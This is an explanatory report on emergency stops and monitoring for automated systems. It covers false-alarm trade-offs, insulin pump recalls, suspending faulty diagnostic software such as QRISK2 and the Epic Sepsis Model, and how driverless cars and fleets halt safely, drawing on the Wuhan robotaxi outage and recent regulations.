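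Only about one stop in eleven is justified. A pump in constant use reaches 10,000 hours in nearly 14 months, so its user would have an unnecessary stop about every six weeks.

| Faults detected | False alarms per hour | Justified stops in 10,000 hours | Unnecessary stops | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
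| 90% | 0.01% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |

Detecting every fault would hardly change the share, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it from 9% to 50%. But a monitor tuned to give fewer false alarms will usually miss more real faults.

A monitor can still be worth having when only 9% of its stops are for real faults, as long as a fault does more than about 11 times as much harm as a stop. In the mammogram example, a fault does 500 times as much harm, so the harm from ten unnecessary stops is small by comparison. For the sleeping pump user, 11 stops would prevent about 990 units of harm but do about 2,200 without a pen, compared with 110 with one.

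Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If each has the error rates above and they fail independently, together they detect 98% of faults and almost never give a false alarm. Two monitors that read the same sensor will often be wrong at the same time, so the gain would be smaller. When there is time, the system can also prompt a person to check before it stops.

Someone whose pump has stopped ten times because of false alarms may also ignore or disable the monitor before a stop is needed.

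### Insulin pumps

An insulin pump delivers insulin through the skin day and night, and automated versions adjust the dose using a glucose sensor. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, while too little causes high blood sugar and can lead to ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal buildup of acids in the blood. The British guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* explains that pump users don't usually take long-acting insulin, so ketoacidosis can develop very quickly if delivery stops.

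Continuing to use a faulty pump can also be dangerous. A 2025 FDA recall notice describes a software defect in two pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. If the pump lost contact with the glucose sensor while readings were high, it could miscalculate the trend across the gap and deliver too much or too little insulin.

Other Tandem pumps stopped delivering insulin when they should have continued. The Mobi pump has a vibration motor that helps alert the user to problems, and it checks the current through that motor. According to the FDA, some versions of the pump's software wrongly detected a motor fault and stopped insulin delivery. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that the problem affected more than 17,700 pumps, and that by early November 2025 Tandem knew of four serious injuries and no deaths.

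It makes sense for a pump to check its alarms, because a user who can't feel a warning may miss a danger. But the Mobi also gives audible warnings, so a failed vibration motor would have removed only one of two ways to reach the user. Stopping the insulin seems out of proportion to that risk, even when the motor really has failed.

A speaker problem in another Tandem pump, the t:slim X2, could stop insulin delivery. University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* counts 700 reported adverse events, including 59 that involved injuries and none that involved a death. According to the FDA, the company's planned update would detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts, giving users a second way to notice the problem.

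An unplanned shutdown can do the same damage as a mistaken emergency stop. In 2024, faulty updates to the phone app for the t:slim X2 insulin pump could make the pump shut down unexpectedly. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reports that the recall covered 85,863 devices. These figures can't be used to calculate how often a stop leads to injury, because they don't include the number of pumps that stopped and people may not report a stop that did no harm.

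Failing to restart a treatment can also cause harm. *A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a patient on an insulin infusion, which staff stopped after a slightly low glucose reading of 69 mg/dL. About three hours later the reading was 182, and under the hospital's protocol staff should have resumed the infusion at half the previous rate. They did not, and they also did not record his glucose every hour as required. The next reading, about seven and a half hours later, was 471. He had gone 11 hours without the infusion and developed ketoacidosis, though the stop was not the only cause.

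Staff had a good reason to stop the infusion, but nothing made them revisit the decision. ISO's rule against automatic restarts protects a worker whose hand may still be in the machine. But leaving an insulin infusion stopped is also dangerous, and the danger grows by the hour. A device could address both risks by sounding an alarm until a person either restarts it or confirms that another source of insulin is in place.

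Hospital records give some idea of how much pump failures matter. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* covers ten years at a Norwegian university hospital, with 276 ketoacidosis admissions of people already diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. Pump failures of any kind caused 24 of these admissions, while forgotten or deliberately omitted insulin caused 91. Only three of the 24 involved an automated pump, but few patients had one, so this doesn't show that automated pumps are safer.

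The British guideline advises all pump users to keep their old insulin pens for emergencies. Manufacturers can typically supply a new pump within 24 hours, but that is too long to go without insulin. A designer can also limit the stop to the part that has failed. A pump that detects a possible fault in its glucose sensor could stop adjusting doses but keep delivering a fixed background dose, much as ISO allows a button to stop only part of an installation. This would not help if the delivery mechanism were faulty.

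An emergency stop doesn't help with a fault that no monitor detects. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* puts a 2026 recall of Omnipod insulin pumps in the most serious class. The pumps could deliver too little insulin. epocrates reports 24 serious adverse events worldwide and warns doctors that affected patients may have persistently high glucose despite following their treatment correctly. In these cases, the monitor is the patient or doctor who suspects the device when the readings don't make sense.

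Hospitals face similar questions with infusion pumps that adjust intravenous drugs automatically. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* studied such pumps in intensive care at four levels of automation. It also examined the clinical system around the pump, including how staff and the device hand over to each other. A stop is one of those handovers, and a nurse who takes over without knowing the recent doses is a poor fallback.

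### Stopping a diagnostic model

Diagnostic software has no movement to halt. It also leaves its errors behind, because a wrong risk score stays in a patient's record and may keep affecting treatment after the software is off. Stopping it properly therefore involves four things:

- withholding its output
- telling the people who use it
- reviewing cases it has already assessed
- returning to work without it

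British general practitioners (GPs) experienced all of this in 2016 with QRISK2, a statistical calculator that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. QRISK2 is much simpler than recent AI, but it raises the same problem. The version built into SystmOne, a patient-record system made by TPP, was calculating the wrong score for some patients.

Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) explains that some clinical codes were missing and others were wrongly translated between two coding systems. The errors, some dating from 2009, affected about 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or roughly 100 at each of 2,600 practices. TPP said most of the errors were too small to change treatment.

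The calculator stayed in use for some months while pop-up messages warned GPs that it might be inaccurate, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. On 29 April, GPs learned how large the problem was and received lists of patients who might be affected. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, then directed TPP to disable the calculator, and GPs instead saw an error message referring them to the online version.

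The fault was fixed by 9 June. MHRA (2016) considered the overall risk to patients low and told them to keep taking their medicines while GPs contacted those with incorrect scores. According to Pulse, TPP acted on advice from NHS England and produced reports identifying four groups of patients to review first.

The months of delay are hard to defend under the stopping rule. Even if the errors were small, stopping would have done little harm, because GPs could get the same calculation from a website that the fault did not affect. A pop-up warning left each GP to work out which scores were wrong, and the scores themselves did not show this.

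Hospital staff at the University of Michigan noticed a problem much sooner. In April 2020, nurses reported that the Epic Sepsis Model was producing too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the data supported the nurses' reports.

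| Week after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert had been 9 or 10% in every earlier week of the study. A simple program set to raise an alarm at 12% would have raised it in the third week, perhaps a week before Michigan's pause. However, these figures combine 24 hospitals, and Michigan's own may have differed.

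More alerts did not necessarily mean more errors. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. A monitor that counts alerts can detect a change, but people have to find out what changed.

Pausing this model probably did patients little harm. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports on an earlier study at the same hospital, in which the model caught few cases of sepsis that clinicians had missed (7%). The nurses could also still use their usual ways of recognising sepsis.

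An organisation may stop an AI tool for reasons other than a wrong answer, such as protecting patient data. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes an American healthcare organisation that blocked a clinical decision support tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into it. Blocking the tool prevented further entries but could not take back the information already sent.

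Strictly speaking, these were pauses or withdrawals rather than emergency stops, because harm was not minutes away. Diagnostic models rarely create such emergencies, since a clinician usually reviews the output before it affects the patient. The exceptions are tools for urgent decisions, such as those that recommend drug doses in intensive care.

### What regulators require after release

A hospital can suspend a failing model only if someone notices the failure. Models can get worse without any change to their software. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* attributes this decline mainly to changes in clinical practice, patients and information systems.

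According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the FDA and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. Many health systems also lack the equipment and expertise to monitor performance routinely. The AI Act has a chapter on monitoring after release, which covers sharing information about serious incidents.

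Regulators have more definite powers, but only once someone has noticed and reported a fault. The MHRA could order TPP to disable its calculator, and the FDA classifies recalls by how dangerous the fault is.

Reporting networks can help by combining cases that look like isolated mistakes to the people who see them. The American patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). But clinicians can report an AI error only if they recognise it as one, and over-reliance tends to prevent that.

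### Should monitored stops be mandatory in diagnosis?

Lawmakers could go further and require every diagnostic AI system to have a monitor that can suspend it. One fault can affect a huge number of patients, while each doctor sees only a few of them. A GP with 100 affected patients among thousands had little chance of discovering the QRISK2 error from her own practice, but a central monitor could compare results across all 2,600 practices. Stopping diagnostic software also usually does less harm than stopping a pump, so under the stopping rule weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

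Leaving the decision to companies and hospitals has drawbacks too. A company that suspends its own product admits a fault and may lose customers, and a busy hospital may put off the decision because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Wong and colleagues hold that any health system that uses AI alerts has a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly.

The most serious objection is that many failures are too slow and hard to notice for an emergency stop to help. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to predict who will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Of the people it ranked in the top tenth for risk in 2016, 18.3% went into hospital or died within that time, compared with 14.3% of those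 it ranked there in 2020. Over the same period, the number of people wrongly flagged as high-risk rose by an estimated 18,288.

A doctor with 20 flagged patients would have seen the number of correct predictions fall from about four to three. Distinguishing such a fall from chance with reasonable confidence would require the outcomes of roughly 370 flagged patients, and each outcome takes 90 days to arrive. The Veterans Health Administration has more than enough patients for this, but a small clinic doesn't.

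It is also doubtful that stopping the score would have been right. The share of veterans who were hospitalized or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the score's detection and false-positive rates had stayed the same, this drop would have reduced the share of correct predictions to about 15%. Most of the decline therefore came from a change in the population rather than from the score getting worse at its task. Adjusting the threshold for "high risk" might have been a better response than switching the score off.

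Some models continue to perform well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals from 2018 to 2021 and found that they remained about as good at ranking patients by risk. But the study's measure doesn't depend on how common a condition is, so it would have missed most of the change in the veterans' score. If a law required monitoring without specifying what to measure, a provider could choose a measure that showed no change.

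Stopping a good system also removes its benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening. If a false alarm suspended the AI during a screening round of 10,000 women, and radiologists returned to standard reading by two people, they would probably find about 14 fewer cancers in that round.

They might not be able to return to it. AI support cut the radiologists' reading by 44% in the same trial, so going back would increase their work by about 79%:

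1 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.79

A hospital that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload could not quickly make up the shortfall. Patients would wait longer, or tired radiologists would read too fast. The staff might also be out of practice at reading without AI, though the evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill is mixed. The longer a hospital uses a system successfully, the more it may depend on it, and the more disruptive a stop will be.

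Hospitals can reduce the harm from an emergency stop by preparing for it. They can keep enough staff to cover urgent cases, schedule regular sessions without AI, and decide in advance which patients can wait. This preparation costs money every year for an event that may never happen, so a hospital might neglect it unless a regulator requires it.

These objections apply more strongly to automatic suspension than to a requirement that hospitals be able to suspend a system. Every hospital that uses diagnostic AI could reasonably be required to name a person who can switch it off, to tell staff clearly when it is off, to keep records that identify affected patients and to have a workable fallback. These measures don't require a perfect monitor, and all of them would have helped in the QRISK2 case.

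Automatic suspension is easier to justify when a fault is sudden and stopping causes little disruption, for example when a new scanner sends images in a format the software can't read properly. When performance declines gradually, the monitor should instead set a deadline for human review, as AEGIS does when performance is below its review threshold but above its rejection limit.

Someone also has to decide when the system is safe to use again. ISO tells operators to inspect a machine before they reset its emergency stop. Similarly, TPP created new code mappings for QRISK2 and had the calculator validated before GPs could use it again. If a hospital only waits for the alerts to die down before switching its model back on, it still hasn't found out why it had to turn the model off.

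## Emergency stops in cars without a driver

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it has to bring itself to a stop in moving traffic. A hospital that switches off a faulty model, by contrast, still has doctors who can read the scans.

### How the car stops itself

The car first has to detect that it can't continue. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 possible reasons, which they sort into three groups:

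- Something goes wrong under the conditions the car was built for, such as a power failure, a lost radio link or sudden ice.
- The car reaches the limits of those conditions, for instance because its sensors no longer give reliable information.
- Something happens that the designers did not plan for, including misbehaviour by passengers.

The car then chooses a manoeuvre. Stopping in its lane is quickest and relies least on damaged equipment, but it leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane but requires working sensors and a free space at the roadside. Driving on slowly may get the car to an exit or a car park, but it keeps a faulty car moving the longest.

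The manoeuvre ends in a stable stopped state, called a mitigated risk condition in the UN's 2026 rules and a minimal risk condition in older texts. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online registry of vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance that the car should be stationary with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing. It could be in a lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

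Kröger and Brettin stress that this is only the least risky state available and may still be unsafe. They suggest that a car should perhaps stay off roads where any stop it could make would be unacceptably dangerous, even if it can handle driving there.

Someone also has to decide when the car may move again. Under EU rules, it may do so only after a person on board, a remote operator or the car's own checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. In Germany, the remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car can't move by itself, only a driver who comes to the scene may move it. The remote operator depends mainly on the car's cameras and radio link, which may be the parts that failed. The operator may also have several cars to deal with at once.

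### When a stop causes a crash

Suppose a driverless car has halted in its lane just beyond a bend, and another car approaches at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance needed to stop is:

27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 42 + 55 = 97 m

If the bend hides the stationary car until it is 70 metres away, the driver has only about 28 metres left to brake and hits the car at about 70 km/h. Braking hardly helps at higher speeds.

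| Speed of the following car | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact if the driver sees the stopped car at 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 35 m | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 69 m | No impact |
| 100 km/h | 97 m | 70 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 147 m | 118 km/h |

If the faulty car had kept going at 30 km/h, the driver behind would only have had to slow down to the same speed. The closing speed would have been 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, and a much shorter gap would have been enough:

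19.4 × 1.5 + 19.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 + 27 = 56 m

Driving slowly to the next exit can therefore be safer than stopping, provided the car can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake. On a city street where traffic moves at 50 km/h, a stopped car is more likely to block the road than to cause a deadly crash.

A sudden stop also endangers whoever is directly behind. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a remotely driven car that loses its connection to the driver. If the car only brakes, a rear-end collision is likely even when it brakes no harder than a human would. The paper recommends fitting a dedicated fallback system.

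### Who else can stop the car

Passengers, company staff, police and regulators can also stop a driverless car or take it off the road, but their powers differ greatly.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ask the car to stop, or call the company's staff | The car chooses the place, and staff may not answer |
| Remote staff | Advise the car, drive it or disable automated driving | They need a working link |
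| Police | Signal to the car, contact the company or move the car | The car may not understand, and may have no steering wheel |
| Regulator | Restrict or suspend the company's permit | This ends a service but doesn't halt a moving car |

Under ISO's rule, a person pressing an emergency stop should not have to weigh the consequences. A passenger's button can meet this rule only if the car chooses where to stop, because a passenger who could make it brake hard past a bend might cause the crash in the example.

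A British paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four activities of remote staff. Staff may observe the fleet, give a car information while it continues to drive itself, or drive it remotely. The fourth activity, remote termination, is the only one that is itself a stop command, and it disables automated driving until someone lifts the ban.

Under another British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs, cars should be able to detect and respond to instructions from police and other officials who direct traffic, such as "pull over" or "move out of the way". Officers may give these instructions with lights, sirens or signs. Manufacturers could also rely on remote staff, or let the officer drive. The last option would not work for a car like Tesla's Cybercab, which has no fixed controls.

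### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, many of these arrangements failed together in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

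Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, TechNode reports. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The longest wait was nearly two hours. Passengers said that SOS buttons didn't work and that the customer hotlines were busy, so some called the police. Other vehicles rear-ended stalled robotaxis, but nobody was injured. Police and company staff went from car to car and had got everyone out by the early hours of 1 April.

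The SOS button worked for at least one passenger. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a man whose car stopped after a turn. The screen told him to stay inside with his seat belt on and promised help within about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who told him that the network had failed and that he could leave. The door opened normally. The button may have failed for others because too many people were calling at once.

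The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. According to EVMagz, industry insiders told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the halt may have been a built-in safety response. ifeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, but it cites no official finding. A city transport official said in April that the results of the investigation would become public, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not disclosed the cause.

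The flashing hazard lights and the hotline's mention of a network fault fit the explanation that the cars stopped as a safety response. If that is right, each car may have worked as its designers intended, and stopping may be a sensible response when one car loses its connection. The designers' mistake would then have been to give 100 cars the same response to a fault they could all have at once, without enough staff to rescue the passengers.

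Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan, and a few weeks later the national government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) explains that companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to more cities. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisation had resumed by late July. In August, Baidu's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts, where traffic is lighter.

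Chinese regulators also changed the rules. Under a draft national standard completed in June, a car with an unstable link or no remote help must control itself safely using its own equipment, ifeng reports. China published its mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A draft road law with specific duties for autonomous vehicles and their manufacturers followed in August 2026. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* attributes the draft to the outage, but that source is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so the link is uncertain. The technical standard addresses the suspected fault much more directly than general duties would.

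### Cruise and the San Francisco power cut

Clearing the lane would have helped in Wuhan, but it can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then moved towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a survey of stopping incidents and notes that the full facts did not come out at first.

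Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but after this collision the car should have stayed still until someone had checked underneath it. No single stopping rule would have worked in both cities, because a car that has lost its connection should try to get out of traffic, while one that may have hit a person should not move at all. The car's software therefore has to identify why the car stopped. If it can't detect whether someone is underneath, the car should stay where it is, because blocking a lane is less harmful than moving with a person under the car.

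Many cars in a fleet can also stop when nothing in them has broken. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stalled, blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Gioino puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, though not all of them may have stalled. The cars all ran similar software and met the same unusual situation at the same time.

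At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, complained that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo has since updated its software. The city had already faced this problem in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach, according to Tandon and colleagues.

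### Police and closed lanes

Other incidents in 2026 involved cars that stopped in the wrong place or failed to stop when people needed them to. In February, a Waymo drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta. In March, another Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, where three people died and 14 went to hospital. Responders eventually steered the car out of the way. Neither Gioino nor Tandon and colleagues link the delay to a death.

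Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. Most human drivers work out what is happening even if they have never seen a traffic break.

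California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the US 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in all its other markets. On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall to fix how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. The fix is a software update, so the cars stay in service.

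By the company's own comparison, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the ban may put some passengers into more dangerous cars. But a good overall record does not rule out danger to a road worker who believes the lane is closed. The department limited the disruption by restricting the ban to freeways.

Tandon and colleagues think driverless cars need to recognise human authority, including when it is expressed through gestures and spoken instructions. That would have helped in all these incidents, but it would also let anyone who can imitate a police officer stop a car. Remote staff could check an unusual instruction if their link to the car worked and they had time.

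### What the new rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, the first global rules for fully automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. The technical regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt in their own law.

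UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. That was too early for Regulation 185, which is still listed as a draft in a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July. Countries have six months to object, and the regulation becomes law unless more than a fifth of them do.

The rules specify when a car must fall back to a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop. Engineers can therefore choose the best place for each situation, which makes sense given how different the Wuhan and Cruise cases were, but it is harder for an authority to say that a particular stop was unacceptable. A separate clause on unreasonable disruption to traffic may help, and British officials have proposed guidance on what it covers.

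Users may ask the car to hand over the driving. Canada, three European countries and a road-safety group warn that the current wording could seem to require the car to begin a handover whenever someone asks. They want the car to begin one only if that person is available to drive. If it abandons a handover because the user isn't ready, they want it to either continue driving or stop safely, and explain why. These changes matter for cars that can issue takeover requests, but a passenger without controls needs a way to request a stop.

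Manufacturers must also monitor their cars in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a duty to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and learn from them. Each car must store data for this purpose. However, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not report a failed fallback if the car reaches a mitigated risk condition, even if it stops in an unsafe place. A car that halted on an elevated road in Wuhan might therefore count as having stopped successfully, although a collision behind it could still require a report.

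The working group has begun listing what to fix. One British suggestion is a requirement for how cars behave when expected remote support doesn't come, which many people suspect happened in Wuhan.

American rules are less settled. The United States has no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles, and the technical regulation doesn't change that by itself. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a comment period, running until July 2027, on topics for new voluntary guidance, which companies can ignore. The topics include emergency responders, remote assistance and work zones. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas has gone further and will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. The state could then threaten to withdraw a company's licence.

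### A single stop for the whole fleet

A company that runs the same software in every car may discover a fault that endangers all of them. With a central stop, it could halt the whole fleet within seconds instead of waiting for each car to detect the fault itself, which a car with faulty software may never do. But a central stop can fail to reach the cars or halt them all by mistake.

The stop command travels over a radio link, so a car without a signal won't receive it. Designers can solve this by making every car stop when it loses the link, but then a network outage halts the fleet. They can instead let the cars carry on, which keeps the fleet running during an outage but means that some cars may never get a stop command. A reasonable compromise is for a car without a link to drive to the nearest safe parking place and wait. This works only if the car can still drive safely, so it doesn't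 help when the fault is in the driving software.

A false alarm is much worse when it stops every car at once. Suppose a company has 100 cars and ten rescue crews, each of which needs 12 minutes to clear a car. If each car stops by mistake once in 100 days, at random, the crews clear about one car a day, and its passenger waits 12 minutes. If a central fault stops all 100 cars at once every 100 days, the number of mistaken stops is the same, but the average wait is 66 minutes and the last passengers wait two hours.

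The harm of stopping therefore grows faster than the number of cars. If that harm is proportional to the time passengers wait, then under the stopping rule the probability of danger must be 5.5 times as high to halt all 100 cars as to halt one. In practice it would probably have to be even higher, because stalled cars also delay the crews. Kröger and Brettin add that the road shoulder may not have room for several cars.

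Many faults don't require an immediate halt. A company could have a series of commands and use the mildest one that deals with the danger:

1. Take no new passengers.
2. Finish current trips and park.
3. Leave certain roads, such as freeways.
4. Pull over at the next safe place.
5. Stop at once.

Waymo paused its freeway service while its city service continued. An immediate stop makes sense only when the next few seconds of driving are more dangerous than standing still in traffic. When the danger is less immediate, the company can send the stop command to one district at a time so that crews can keep up.

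A central stop would also attract attackers, since one forged command could block a city. Requiring two employees to approve a command would make misuse harder. The delay would hardly matter for the first three commands, but it could make the last one useless. One solution is to let one employee stop a single car immediately but require a second employee's approval to stop the whole fleet.

The central stop and the rescue should not share weak points. If the SOS button, the remote staff and the stop command all depend on the same network, one failure strands passengers and cuts them off from help. A company also needs enough crews for its worst night, which is expensive because they will usually have little to do. Regulators could test whether the company is ready by requiring a drill in which it cuts the link to a few dozen cars on closed roads, while inspectors record where each car stops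 and how long the people inside wait for help.
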